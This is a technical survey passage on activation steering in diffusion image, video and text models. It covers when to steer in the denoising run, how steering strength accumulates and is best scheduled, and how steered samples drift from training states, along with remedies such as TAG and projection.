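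Published tests of timing mostly concern images, but *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (Cheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for video. Its method uses the fact that a single hidden dimension in these models can hold values more than 50 times the average. These values are largest in the first frame and along the borders of later frames, and this pattern is strongest early in the run. Raising the values in those places reduces the updates that the following layers make there. The method aims to improve video in general rather than steer a particular concept.

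In Wan2.1-1.3B, a text-to-video model, the quality score without steering was 82.01 out of 100. Steering the first 5 steps raised it to 82.13, the first 20 to 82.24 and the first 50 to 82.13. Steering 5 or 50 steps thus gave about half the gain of steering 20, but these differences are tiny. The unsteered model scored 81.81 in the main comparison, so two measurements of the same model differed by 0.20, while the best gain from steering was 0.23. All three runs started steering at the first step, so they don't measure the effect of steering only the later steps.

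*Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026) describes a way to steer networks that generate short sequences of robot movements by flow matching. The method multiplies the hidden states of one layer by the same fixed matrix at every flow step, so it doesn't separate the effects of early and late steps.

### Why papers disagree about early and late steps

Findings differ on whether steering works best early or late, partly because "early" and "late" mean different things in different papers. The table converts the stages to noise levels in diffusion units where possible, using Stable Diffusion 1.4's standard schedule and the earlier formula for flow models.

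| Work | Model and steps | What early or late means |
|---|---|---|
| Tinaz and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 1.4, 50 steps | Early: σ from 14.6 to 2.3; middle: from 2.3 to 0.57; final: below 0.57 |
| Meral and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, 40 steps | Early: the first 20 steps, with σ of 3 or more |
| Wu and Summa | Stable Diffusion 1.5, 30 steps | Late: a gate that rises smoothly towards the last step |
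| Konovalova and colleagues | FLUX.1-schnell, 4 steps | Late: the last two steps |

The first half of the steps in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium takes place at noise levels that Tinaz and colleagues would call early, and the levels they call middle all fall in the second half. A finding that the first half matters most in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium therefore doesn't contradict a finding that the middle steps matter in the model they studied.

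Meral and colleagues found that steering the early half of the denoising steps gave far more of the benefit of their fitted vectors than steering the late half. When they restricted steering to the early half, the text stream and the prompted pass, they still got 89.5% of the gain in spelling and 73.7% of the gain in human preference. Spelling depends on which letter goes where, so in this respect it resembles layout, even though it looks like a fine detail. Preference may depend more on colour and finish, in which case later steps would matter more for it. The experiment can't confirm this, because the restricted steering also left out the image stream.

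One of their measurements helps explain why a single vector often seems sufficient for a whole run. For the preference-tuned model, the average change in hidden states over the first five steps had a cosine similarity of only 0.09 with the change over the last five. Yet one set of vectors for the entire run gave nearly the same gain as separate sets for the two halves. A poor direction at the late steps therefore seems to reduce the gain only slightly here too.

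The remaining disagreement is mostly about style. Sammani and colleagues report that style is set early, Tinaz and colleagues that it can still be changed in the middle steps, and Wu and Summa that it responds to late steering. These studies measure style differently. Turning a photograph into an image that a vision-language model classifies as a sketch requires changing outlines and colours throughout, whereas a small rise in CLIP similarity to Art Nouveau can come from changes to colour and texture that leave every object in place. Wu and Summa's late gate also opens gradually, so it may cover some of the steps that Tinaz and colleagues call the middle, and its steering directions are trained on the style itself.

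The number of steps limits how precisely steering can be timed. After the start, a four-step model has only three points where steering can be turned on or off, so one step may cover both the end of layout and the beginning of style. This is one reason to be careful with the earlier result that late steering failed to remove Snoopy in FLUX.1-schnell. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that early steps also have the most effect in text models, where the noise consists of masked tokens.

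A fairer test for a new feature would define the stages by noise level, steer one stage at a time, and raise the strength until the images differ from their unsteered versions by the same LPIPS distance for every stage. The stage that changes the feature most would then be the most selective. Without this adjustment, a stage can look best only because its edits were stronger.

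## How strength adds up over steps and how to spread it

The total steering a sample gets depends on both the strength at each step and the number of steps. A strength of 1 at each step adds up to 4 over four steps and 50 over fifty. Whether the longer run also changes the sample more depends on the sampler.

### Changing the number of steps

In Asyrp, every step passes the whole shift in the prediction on to the next state, so more steps produce a larger edit. Kwon and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each h-space shift by S/S̃, where S is the number of steps in training and S̃ is the number in generation. They train with 40 steps and generate with 1,000, so each shift is 0.04 times its trained size and the sum over the run stays the same. In their example images, the smile was about equally strong at both settings and the 1,000-step images were cleaner, though they took 40 seconds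 instead of 1.5.

The rule that equal sums have equal effects assumes that both runs spread their steps over the noise levels in the same way and that the network responds in proportion to the shift. If the longer run puts most of its extra steps near the end, more of the total falls at low noise, where few steps remain to amplify or undo it. If the network's response levels off for large shifts, 25 small shifts do more than a single shift 25 times as large.

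With an ordinary sampler, dividing the steering strength by the number of steps would be a mistake. A constant shift adds up to about the same total however many steps the sampler takes, because each step applies a smaller fraction of it when there are more steps. Someone who switches a model from 4 steps to 28 and divides the strength by seven would therefore get only about a seventh of the original total shift.

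Kwon and colleagues also found that a constant shift can come close to shifts learned for each step, at least for aligned faces. They averaged the learned shifts over the editing interval and added this average at every step. For smiles and other edits close to the training data, the images were almost the same, apart from small differences in details such as hair. The match was less close for looks the model had never seen, such as Pixar characters.

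### The best schedule for a fixed cost

In *Steering Without Breaking*, Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah work out the best schedule for masked diffusion language models under simple assumptions. Each step t has a sensitivity s_t, which is how far one unit of strength at that step moves the attribute in the finished text, such as the probability that a classifier labels it positive. Each step also has a penalty, which they measure by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

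These models draw tokens at random at each step, with probabilities that depend only on the current text. The divergence between complete steered and unsteered runs is therefore the sum of the divergences at the single steps. At one step, the divergence is zero without steering and can never be negative, so a very weak push barely changes it. For small strengths it grows with the square of the strength:

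total cost = ½ × the sum of c_t α_t²

total shift = the sum of s_t α_t.

Doubling the strength at one step doubles that step's contribution to the shift but quadruples its penalty. The faster growth of the penalty favours spreading the steering across steps, while unequal sensitivities favour concentrating it. A small increase in α_t raises the shift at rate s_t and the penalty at rate c_t α_t. Under the best schedule, the extra shift per unit of extra penalty, s_t/(c_t α_t), is the same at every step. The best strength is therefore proportional to s_t/c_t, the step's sensitivity divided by its penalty coefficient.

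In an example with four steps, each step has c = 1, and the sensitivities are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. A constant strength of 1 shifts the attribute by 1 at a total cost of 2. The table compares this schedule with three others that have the same total cost.

| Schedule | Strength at each step | Total shift |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1.94, 0.28, 0.28, 0.28 | 1.44 |
| First step only | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 1.40 |
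| Constant | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 |
| Second step only | 0, 2, 0, 0 | 0.20 |

In general, the best schedule beats the constant one by a factor whose square is

(sum of s_t²/c_t) × (sum of c_t) / (sum of s_t)²,

which is 0.52 × 4 / 1 = 2.08 here, and √2.08 = 1.44. Simply switching steering on at the right step already gives 97% of the best shift, so fine adjustments add little when one step dominates. Choosing the wrong step is far worse than not choosing at all. A constant schedule is a reasonable default for anyone unsure of the timing.

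Greater damage at the sensitive steps can also cancel the advantage of pushing harder there. If a push at the first step in the example did 7 units of damage instead of 1, sensitivity divided by damage would be 0.1 at every step, and the constant schedule would be best. This could easily happen in image models, where the early steps respond most to steering but a push there also rearranges the whole picture.

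The theorem holds only for weak steering. It assumes that pushes at different steps add up, but in the two-valued example one early push settles the outcome and further pushes only carry the sample too far. The divergence also counts every departure from the unsteered text, including the change the user wanted, so it doesn't measure damage alone. With a deterministic image sampler, the divergence is infinite because the steered and unsteered next states are two separate points. The algebra still works with another quadratic measure, such as the squared size of the push, but using it requires showing that it tracks image quality.

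### When attributes form in four text models

Sensitivity and cost are both hard to measure, so Zhou and colleagues use the growth of the model's own features for the attribute as a stand-in. They assume that the model is most sensitive to steering while these features are growing, and that costs change slowly by comparison. They trained sparse autoencoders on four diffusion language models. MDLM and SEDD (124 million parameters each) generate 1,024 tokens in 1,024 steps without a prompt. LLaDA (8 billion) and DREAM (7 billion) continue neutral openings such as "I think this is" for 64 tokens, LLaDA in 64 steps and DREAM in 256.

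The attributes were positive sentiment, sport as the topic, and style (formal for the small models, informal for the large ones). For each attribute and layer, they steered with the 20 features that best separated two contrasting sets of texts, such as positive and negative film reviews. To see when these features grow, they generated 5,000 texts per model, kept those in which a classifier clearly detected the attribute, and recorded the features at every step.

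On MDLM, topic features reached half their total growth after 2% of the run, and sentiment features after 23%. The first eighth of the run accounted for 71% of topic growth on MDLM and 75% on SEDD. On LLaDA, 72% of sentiment growth came in the first eighth, while topic and style growth was more spread out. On DREAM, all the growth for every attribute came in the last quarter, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to DREAM's origin as a model that generated one token at a time.

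An adaptive schedule built from these profiles divides the run into equal blocks and measures the growth in each, counting any decline as zero. It then divides each block's growth by the largest value and multiplies the result by α to set the block's strength, so the block with the most growth gets the full α. An interval schedule, modelled on a method that limits classifier-free guidance to some noise levels, applies constant strength during the shortest stretch that contains 80% of the growth and no steering outside it.

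### Constant, interval and adaptive schedules compared

For each schedule and task, Zhou and colleagues generated 200 texts at every strength from 1 to 20. Among the strengths that passed a quality limit, they chose the one with the highest classifier confidence. They mostly measured quality by perplexity, which is lower when the text is more probable under another language model, so lower is better. On LLaDA, strong steering produced repetitive text with misleadingly low perplexity, so they used fluency ratings from a language model instead. The table gives averages over the three single attributes, with confidence first and quality second.

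| Model and quality measure | No steering | Constant | Interval | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM, perplexity | 34.2%, 46.0 | 89.5%, 86.3 | 89.6%, 88.5 | 89.1%, 59.7 |
| SEDD, perplexity | 33.4%, 48.1 | 97.7%, 83.8 | 96.5%, 67.7 | 89.1%, 48.9 |
| DREAM, perplexity | 30.8%, 8.6 | 99.5%, 35.8 | 99.2%, 26.7 | 98.8%, 20.8 |
| LLaDA, fluency out of 5 | 35.1%, 3.56 | 95.0%, 2.56 | 91.6%, 2.64 | 84.8%, 2.97 |

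The result is clearest on MDLM, where the adaptive schedule had nearly the same confidence as the constant one and much lower perplexity. On SEDD and LLaDA, the adaptive schedule had 9 to 10 points less confidence, so some of its better quality may come from lighter steering. The method for choosing the strength also puts the constant schedule at a disadvantage, because it accepts any gain in confidence, however small, until perplexity reaches 100. For the sports topic on MDLM, it chose a constant schedule with 99.9% confidence and a perplexity of 97.2, when slightly weaker steering might have produced much more readable text.

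Comparisons at matched points avoid this problem. The table shows how often the first schedule in each pair did better.

| Pair | Better quality at equal confidence | Equal or better quality at equal α | Higher confidence at equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive and constant | 82.2% | 97.5% | 46.7% |
| Adaptive and interval | 71.5% | 95.0% | 47.5% |
| Interval and constant | 66.5% | 92.9% | 44.6% |

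The first column is the best evidence for adaptive schedules. The second is weak evidence because the adaptive weights are never above 1, so the same α gives less steering. For example, when one of eight blocks has 71% of the growth, the weights add up to 1/0.71 = 1.4, compared with 8 for a constant schedule. The third column is hard to reconcile with the first, because a schedule with a better trade-off should also win most comparisons at equal quality, but the adaptive schedule won slightly fewer than half. Saturation may be part of the reason, since ties and tiny differences decide the comparison once the classifier is almost certain under both schedules.

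Zhou and colleagues also compared the schedules on tasks that steer two or three attributes at once, across 28 combinations of model and task. With each schedule at its chosen strength, adaptive steering had significantly better quality than the next-best schedule in 22 of them. Using fluency ratings to measure quality on every model lowers that count to 14, partly because most ratings for the small models cluster around 2.

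DREAM is the main exception. Adaptive steering had worse quality than the next-best schedule in four combinations, three of them tasks with several attributes on DREAM. For sentiment and topic together, the adaptive schedule had a perplexity of 48.5, compared with 21.8 for the constant schedule. One likely reason is that all of DREAM's growth comes in the last quarter, so the adaptive schedule concentrates its steering in a short stretch with few steps left afterwards.

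The balance between attributes also seems to matter. Topic features separate texts two to three times as strongly as sentiment features, so a strength that suits sentiment can be far too high for topic. Zhou and colleagues found the strength each attribute needed on its own and scaled the attributes to match, which gave topic 0.4 times the strength of sentiment on DREAM. This lowered the adaptive schedule's average perplexity on DREAM's combined tasks by 26.8 and left confidence about the same. Much of the trouble on these tasks may have come from too much topic steering, regardless of when it was applied.

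Adaptive schedules make it easier to use one strength across tasks, even where their trade-off is no better. When the researchers used one strength for all seven tasks on a model, the adaptive schedule lost an average of 0.2 to 1.2 points of confidence compared with tuning each task separately. The constant schedule lost 1.4 to 9.2 points, because a strength low enough to keep the output readable on the most fragile task was too weak for the others.

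Sparse-autoencoder features aren't the best choice on every model, even with a good schedule. On DREAM, a plain difference-of-means vector at constant strength reached 95.5% confidence on single attributes with a perplexity of 12.2. On MDLM, the same kind of vector reached 69.9% with a perplexity of 309. These vectors were added at every step, so the comparison doesn't show how much an adaptive schedule would help a plain vector.

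### Does feature growth show where steering works?

According to the theorem, strength should be proportional to sensitivity, but the adaptive schedule bases it on feature growth. Zhou and colleagues describe the link between growth and sensitivity as plausible but not formally verified. They also note that the schedule would do worse than a constant one if the two peaked at different times.

This happens in the two-valued example. In the unsteered run, the prediction grows in size by 0.02, 0.06, 0.28 and 0.62 during the first four steps, so a schedule based on growth puts most of its strength at σ = 0.5. But pushes have the most effect earlier, at σ = 2 and σ = 1. If the aim is just to bring the state to the midpoint before the last step, the growth-based schedule needs a sum of squared pushes about 2.4 times as large as a constant schedule does. The growth comes late here because the prediction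 becomes confident only after the state has moved to one side.

Text models may behave differently, and Zhou and colleagues found some evidence of this for certain features. Early in a run, MDLM's topic features were more active at masked positions than at filled ones, so they can influence words the model has yet to choose. The sentiment features in the shallowest layer studied were active almost entirely on words already in place, and the best time to steer may come before their activity grows.

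They tested the theory by checking whether attributes with more concentrated growth gain more from the adaptive schedule. When costs are equal and growth matches sensitivity, their measure of concentration equals the 2.08 in the four-step example. It ranged from 1.44 to 5.01, so the best schedule would shift an attribute 1.2 to 2.2 times as far as a constant schedule at the same cost. The three attributes ranked the same by concentration as by quality gain on MDLM, SEDD and LLaDA, and the rankings partly matched on DREAM. Random orderings would agree this well about 0.7% of the time.

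But this test compares the schedules at equal α. A more concentrated profile gives lower weights outside its peak, so it delivers less steering and should do less damage even if timing doesn't matter. The match also depends on the quality measure, since only LLaDA keeps the perfect order when quality is measured by fluency ratings. DREAM has the most concentrated profiles but not the largest gains. To measure sensitivity directly, one could steer a single block at a time, at a small strength, and record how much the finished text changes.

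### Pushes that adjust to the sample

All three schedules fix the strength at each step before the run begins. Other methods let it depend on the sample. SHIFT, for example, weakens its push once a classifier no longer detects the concept. *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models* (Wang, Belkin and Wang, 2026) uses two kinds of push at different noise levels. Its method, NA-RFM, uses labelled images of the target to steer image models that take no prompt.

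At high noise, NA-RFM changes the clean-sample prediction directly. It treats the target images as one bell-shaped cloud and the whole training set as another. For each cloud, a formula gives the best clean-sample prediction from the current state, and the method adds a multiple λ of the difference between the two. Along a direction in which both clouds have variance ν, the difference is

(target mean − overall mean) × σ²/(ν + σ²).

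With ν = 1, the last factor is 0.94 at σ = 4, 0.5 at σ = 1 and 0.06 at σ = 0.25, so the correction shrinks as the noise decreases. If the variances differ, the correction also depends on the state.

At middle and low noise, the method adds a steering vector to one block of the U-Net. The vector comes from a Recursive Feature Machine, a classifier that gradually learns which directions best separate the target from everything else. The method scales the vector to a fixed multiple of the current hidden state's length. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, this multiple was 1, and the sampler also doubled the resulting change in the prediction.

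Wang and colleagues tested the parts separately on CIFAR-10, with a classifier deciding whether each image belonged to the target class.

| Steering | Images in the target class | FID |
|---|---|---|
| High-noise correction, λ = 3 | 62% | 99 |
| High-noise correction, λ = 8 | 80% | 120 |
| Activation steering at all steps | 94.8% | 40.3 |
| Both, each in its own noise range | 96.6% | 41.4 |

The best earlier method in the comparison, which uses a classifier trained on noisy images, reached 86.0% with an FID of 41.9. Activation steering accounts for nearly all of NA-RFM's lead, and the high-noise correction adds less than two points. In SiT-XL/2, a diffusion transformer, the correction alone put 12.9% of images in the target class, and adding activation steering raised this to 61.3%.

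The choice of block changed the result more than the correction did. In a smaller test, steering the last block before the bottleneck put 97.9% of images in the target class, compared with 47.4% for steering the bottleneck itself. An edit before the bottleneck reaches the second half of the network both through the bottleneck and along a skip connection.

Another test used activation steering alone and varied which of the 100 steps received it.

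| Steps with steering | Images in the target class |
|---|---|
| Last 10 | 35.2% |
| Last 20 | 60.8% |
| Last 30 | 75.6% |
| Last 50 | 90.2% |
| All 100 | 94.3% |
| First 50 | 24.2% |

Guessing would give 10%. The strength setting was the same throughout, so steering over a longer stretch also meant more steering in total, and we can't tell from the table how much of the difference among the late steps is due to amount and how much to timing. The two halves are equally long, so they can be compared fairly, and steering in the second half was far more effective. On the usual linear noise schedule, though, the last 50 steps start at a noise level of about 3.4, which Tinaz and colleagues would still count as early.

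The weak result for the first half may also be due more to the vector than to the timing. Wang and colleagues learned the vector from photographs with a little noise added. At high noise, the hidden states of such photographs contain almost no information about the class, and vectors learned at σ = 5 steered worse. Matching the vector to the noise level isn't enough either. When they steered only in a narrow band near the noise level where they had learned the vector, just 13.4% of images were in the target class.

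Adjusting the push to the sample can avoid overshooting. In the two-valued example, adding 0.6 to the prediction at every step ends at +1.60, while adding it only when the prediction is negative ends at +1.00, because the first push is enough. But the same rule fails when only one training example in ten is +1. The prediction then stays negative throughout, so the push is added at every step, and the sample ends at −0.40, which is not a valid output. The rule therefore needs a noise level at which steering stops even if the prediction is still negative.

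## Drift away from the states the model was trained on

At each noise level, the network is trained on clean samples with Gaussian noise of that size added. During generation, its input states come from its own earlier predictions and from any steering. Drift is the mismatch between the states a sampler reaches at a noise level and the training states at that level. *SOAR* (2026) defines it this way for flow models, using the older name "exposure bias". Some drift occurs without steering, because an error in one prediction shifts every later state.

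Steering doesn't necessarily cause drift. In the two-valued example, training states at σ = 2 have a standard deviation of 2.24, so a push from −0.159 to +0.141 moves the state between two values that are both common in training. Repeated pushes become a problem when they carry the state to values that were rare or absent in training. A perfect denoiser would still predict correctly there, but a trained network has to extrapolate.

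A state can have the wrong amount of noise for its step, or it can have the right amount of noise on a picture unlike anything in the training data. Most of the research is about the amount of noise, which is much easier to measure.

### Drift as extra noise

Zhong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Noise Shift for Denoising Generative Models via Noise Awareness Guidance*, treat all accumulated error as additional noise. They assume that a generated state equals a proper training state plus an independent Gaussian error with standard deviation σ_e. The variances add, so the real noise level is

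√(σ² + σ_e²).

With σ = 0.5 and σ_e = 0.2, the actual noise level √(σ² + σ_e²) is √0.29, or about 0.54. The sampler still gives the network the label 0.5 and uses 0.5 to compute the step size. Zhong and colleagues call the difference between the actual and labeled levels noise shift. The value √0.29 is exact in diffusion units. A flow model also scales down the clean sample, so its ratio of noise to signal matches a level of about 0.52, and the whole state is about 4% too large.

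To look for the shift, researchers adapted SiT-XL/2, a flow transformer for images, to estimate a state's noise level. They applied it to states from 5,000 generation runs and to 5,000 real images with added noise. At the same nominal noise level, the generated states appeared noisier than the noised real images, most clearly at middle noise levels. The shift grew until signal and noise were about equal, then stayed roughly constant.

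Their correction has the same form as classifier-free guidance. They briefly fine-tune the model with the noise level sometimes hidden, then amplify the difference between its predictions with and without that information. This lowered FID from 8.61 to 2.26, but ordinary classifier-free guidance reached 2.06 on the same model, and the two together reached 1.72. Some of the gain may come from general sharpening rather than correcting the noise level. The experiments cover sampling with and without guidance, but not activation steering.

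In *Elucidating the SNR-t Bias of Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency without a trained estimator. They gave a network noisy images with the wrong noise label, and it predicted more noise when the image was noisier than its label. At every step, it also predicted more noise for generated states than for real images with the correct amount of noise. They conclude that generated states are too noisy.

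This account only partly fits a steering push. Suppose a push moves every entry of the state by 0.2, some up and some down, in a fixed pattern. This leaves the state about as far from the clean sample as random error of that size would, so a simple measure of the noise level would again give 0.54. But the network may process the pattern as part of the picture. If the pattern makes the image brighter, the correct interpretation is a brighter image with a noise level of 0.5.

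Fixed pushes also build up faster than random errors. If later steps neither amplify nor shrink them, 25 pushes of 0.02 in the same direction add up to 0.5, while 25 independent random errors of the same size add up to about 0.1 because they partly cancel. At σ = 0.5, the random errors would raise the noise level only to 0.51, but the fixed pushes would move the state by as much as the noise does.

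### Temporal Alignment Guidance

Park and colleagues, in *Temporal Alignment Guidance*, study what happens when an outside push is present. Their method, TAG, trains a small classifier to identify the noise level of a state. At each step the sampler then moves the state in the direction that makes the correct level more probable. If p_t(y) is the probability density of state y at level t, and the levels are equally common, the classifier's ideal output is

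p(t | y) = p_t(y) / (the sum of p_k(y) over all levels k).

Changing the state to increase the probability of its intended noise level pulls it towards the distribution for that level and away from the distributions for other levels. The correction depends only on how probable the state is at each level relative to the others, so a malformed hand with exactly the right amount of noise could get no correction, because the state is about equally improbable at neighbouring levels. Zhong and colleagues make a similar point about their own measure, noting that removing noise shift doesn't guarantee a good image.

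The toy experiment uses two round clusters in the plane, centred at (10, 10) and (−10, −10), with 100 denoising steps. At every step, Park and colleagues add −0.01 times the current state, so the push changes with the state. They measure the damage by Wasserstein distance, the average distance that points would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It was 6.46 with the push alone and about 1.7 with TAG.

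This push is unusually easy for TAG to detect because it changes the state's distance from the origin, and in this type of diffusion model the clusters' distance from the origin also changes with the noise level. A steering vector that moves both clusters sideways might be harder to detect.

A harsher test of TAG on CIFAR-10 added fresh random noise to the state at each of 50 steps. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, FID rose to 193.7, compared with 11.8 for undisturbed sampling. TAG lowered it to 115.6, reversing less than half of the increase. Random noise also fits the assumption behind noise-level correction better than steering does.

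Park and colleagues also used TAG with classifier guidance, which pushes the sample state along the gradient of a classifier's score for the target. Increasing the guidance strength from 1 to 5 lowered the share of CIFAR-10 images in the target class from 57.5% to 29.4% without TAG, and from 63.2% to 41.0% with it. All these pushes act on the sample state, so the results don't show how well TAG works with activation steering.

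### How the network's type of prediction affects drift

Lee and Lee ask whether drift depends on what the network outputs. A network can predict the noise, the velocity or the clean sample, and the sampler can convert any of these into a clean-sample prediction. The conversion changes the size of the network's error, so the choice matters unless the network is perfect. In a flow model, recovering the clean sample from predicted noise means dividing by the clean sample's weight in the state, 1 − σ, which is close to zero near pure noise.

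They then bound how much these errors disturb classifier guidance over a whole run. The proof assumes the guidance gradient changes at a limited rate as the clean-sample prediction changes. The figures below also require the network's error to be the same size at every step. Each figure is the accumulated bound per unit of that error, without the constants that all three types share.

| Network predicts | Error multiplied by | Total from σ = 0.99 | Total from σ = 0.999 | Samples near the data, 512 dimensions |
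|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | σ/(1 − σ) | 3.6 | 5.9 | 0.5% |
| Velocity | σ | 0.49 | 0.50 | 21.5% |
| Clean sample | 1 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 93.3% |

For noise prediction, the bound grows without limit as the starting point approaches pure noise, though only logarithmically. The other two bounds stay finite. An infinite upper bound doesn't prove that samples will drift far, and the sum doesn't account for how later steps change earlier errors.

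The last column comes from a test on two crossed lines embedded in a 512-dimensional space. Lee and Lee trained three networks that differed only in what they predicted, and applied the same classifier guidance to each over 100 steps. They counted a sample as near the data if it fell within the distance from the lines that covers 95% of real points. Clean-sample prediction did best, even though velocity prediction has the smallest bound when prediction errors are equal. Lee and Lee attribute this to unequal errors, because noise fills all 512 dimensions and the data fills very few, so predictions that include noise start with larger errors.

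In another test, large image models were guided towards 143 bird species. At the same classifier accuracy of about 26.6%, FID against real photographs of the target birds was 32.9 for a clean-sample model, 34.7 for a velocity model and 38.1 for a noise model. The clean-sample model also has a different architecture and works directly on pixels. The velocity and noise models share an architecture and a compressed image space, so the gap between those two is better evidence for the effect of the prediction type.

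Classifier guidance computes its push from the clean-sample prediction, so errors in that prediction corrupt the push. A fixed steering vector doesn't depend on the prediction, so the divergence result doesn't carry over to it. The conversion factor may still matter, because a steering vector that shifts the predicted noise by the same amount at every step shifts the clean-sample prediction far more at high noise than at low noise. Lee and Lee didn't test this, as their pushes also act only on the sample state.

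### The pull back towards the data

Denoising works against drift because every step moves the state towards the clean-sample prediction. Alieva, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Support recovery of diffusion models under the manifold hypothesis*, prove that this pull can bring samples to the data despite large errors in the score, (D − y)/σ². They assume that the data lie on a smooth, closed surface of lower dimension than the space around it, and that no part of the surface has zero or infinite density. With the usual random sampler and very small steps, the sample reaches this surface from any starting point, even if the score is wrong by almost half its size at every state and noise level. For steps that shrink in a fixed ratio, they prove the same for any relative error below 100%.

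The sample may reach the wrong part of the surface. Every face that Alieva and colleagues' model produces could be realistic, and far too many could still be of one kind. Steering aims for such a shift, because its purpose is to change which realistic image appears.

Their condition also shows why steering should stop before the run ends. A shift g in the prediction changes the score by g/σ², a relative change of |g|/|y − D|. In an image, the entries of y − D are typically about as large as σ, so a constant shift of 0.1 per entry is 2.5% of the score at σ = 4, 50% at σ = 0.2 and 100% at σ = 0.1. Even weak constant steering eventually breaks the condition, because σ keeps falling. Once steering stops, the guarantee applies again from whatever state the run has reached.

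But the theorem requires the error bound to hold everywhere, including at states far from anything in training. Drift is a problem because a trained network may not meet that requirement. *Let It Go or Learn to Self-Correct* (2026) describes such a failure in models that generate grids with strict rules, where the sampler can enter states from which the network no longer reliably predicts valid grids. The paper's remedy is to train the model further on noisy versions of its own predictions, with the original valid grid as the target.

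Even with accurate predictions, the repair can be slower than it looks. A deterministic step that shrinks a displacement by the factor r also shrinks the noise level by r, so the displacement stays just as large relative to the noise until the end. For example, a state with real noise of 0.54 at a nominal level of 0.5 will have 0.27 at a nominal 0.25. A random sampler gives the old state a weight of r² and adds fresh noise, which brings the real noise to about 0.255 at the same nominal level.

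The pull towards the training data can repair a push or erase its effect, depending on which clean samples still fit the state. Suppose steering pushes an image from day towards night and also adds a faint grid pattern. If night scenes are still possible, later steps can keep the darkness and remove the pattern. If the image has already settled on daylight, later steps remove both. They also remove a style that the training data don't contain, because there is no realistic image of that kind for the sampler to move towards. A remedy that pulls harder towards the training data would weaken such an edit.

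### Comparing the remedies

The simplest remedy is to stop steering early. This adds no computation, and the remaining denoising steps can repair the sample, but it doesn't suit features that respond only near the end.

Steering may also make the hidden state at the steered layer unusual, so the layers after it may respond badly within the same pass. To address this, SHIFT restores the hidden state's length after adding its vector, and *GeoNaviDiff* rotates the hidden state, which keeps its length fixed. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) shows that, for language models, these two operations are equivalent if they produce the same final angle.

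A hidden state of normal length can still be abnormal in other ways, and neither method prevents a small push from building up in the sample state over many steps. A longer hidden state isn't always harmful, either. The vectors that worked well for Wang and colleagues on CIFAR-10 were as long as the hidden state, and adding such a vector at right angles to the state makes it 41% longer.

A more thorough approach is to train a model of normal hidden states. *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) trains a diffusion model on the hidden states of a language model. After steering, it adds some noise to the hidden state and uses the diffusion model to denoise it. This produced more fluent text at the same concept strength. In an image model, the same method would require running a second diffusion process inside every denoising step.

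Projection removes the part of a push most likely to cause drift. In *DPAC* (2025), by Lee, Lee and colleagues, a classifier's gradient w pushes the sample state during roughly the last 20% of steps. With s for the score, the method replaces the push by

w − (w·s/‖s‖²) s.

The score points along the estimated noise, so the projection removes the part of the push that would directly add or remove noise. At high strength, FID was 44.9 with DPAC and 69.4 with the unprojected method. At each method's best setting, the difference was much smaller, 33.9 against 34.7. DPAC also rescales the projected push to a fixed length, which may account for some of the gain.

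Projection may have little effect on a fixed steering vector. Stable Diffusion's sample state for a 512 × 512 image has 16,384 dimensions. In a space that large, a fixed direction and fresh random noise typically have a cosine of about 0.008, so projection would remove less than 1% of the push. The overlap becomes large only after earlier pushes have built up in the state, when the sample has already drifted.

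Park and colleagues applied several corrections towards the right noise level to the same classifier-guided model on CIFAR-10, so the corrections can be compared directly.

| Correction | FID | Images in the target class |
|---|---|---|
| None | 217.1 | 57.5% |
| TAG | 190.4 | 63.2% |
| Rescaling the predicted noise | 186.0 | 53.0% |
| Shifting the noise level given to the network | 237.0 | 60.8% |
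| Replacing the noise level with a classifier's estimate | 213.4 | 29.4% |
| Extra steps along the score | 226.8 | 58.2% |

TAG is the only correction that improves both measures by more than a few points. Rescaling gives a slightly lower FID but moves fewer images into the target class. The FIDs are very high partly because each was computed from only 512 images per class. In a separate test with a stronger guidance method and 50,000 images, TAG lowered FID from 77.5 to 47.1 and raised the share of images in the target class from 54.3% to 84.4%.

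A more accurate sampler does not fix steering drift. *Rethinking Refinement* (2026) separates errors in the model's predictions from errors caused by large sampling steps, and reports that correcting the step errors helps little once the sampler is accurate. Steering changes the model's predictions, so a more accurate sampler just follows the altered path more closely.

These remedies act at different points, so they can be combined. For activation steering, a sensible order is to stop steering as early as possible without losing the feature, then limit unusual hidden states, and add a noise-level correction only if measurements show a shift. The evidence for the noise-level correction is indirect because it comes from other kinds of intervention.

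### Measuring drift

The most direct measure compares steered states during the run with real examples with the correct amount of noise. Park and colleagues use the Time-Gap, the average difference between a state's actual step and the step their classifier assigns to it. A low Time-Gap does not guarantee quality. In their test with added noise of 0.1, raising TAG's strength from 1 to 2 reduced the Time-Gap from 41.8 to 39.0 but worsened FID from 120.9 to 132.6.

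Yu and colleagues use the size of the predicted noise, which needs no extra network. Random noise and an accumulated steering push both enlarge y − D, so this measure can't distinguish them. Lee, Lee and colleagues measure the total squared size of the pushes, scaled by the noise that a random sampler adds. This equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between steered and unsteered runs and, as in text models, it includes the intended change.

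FID and CLIP scores are computed only from finished images, and each can miss drift. If steering turns varied birds into one species, FID against varied birds rises even when every picture is realistic. In Lee and Lee's test, this FID was 6.9 for the clean-sample model and 6.7 for the noise model, but the comparison with the target birds gave 32.9 and 38.1. FID between steered and unsteered images, which Konovalova and colleagues use to measure side effects, also can't distinguish damage from harmless change.

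A damaged image can still match its description and keep a high CLIP score. *Q-Drift* (Ryu, Salzmann and Javed, 2026) studies the errors that arise when a model stores its numbers with fewer bits. Like steering, these errors change the network's internal computation at every step, although they are closer to random noise. A small correction to each sampling step improved image quality as measured by FID, lowering it by up to 4.79, while CLIP scores stayed about the same.

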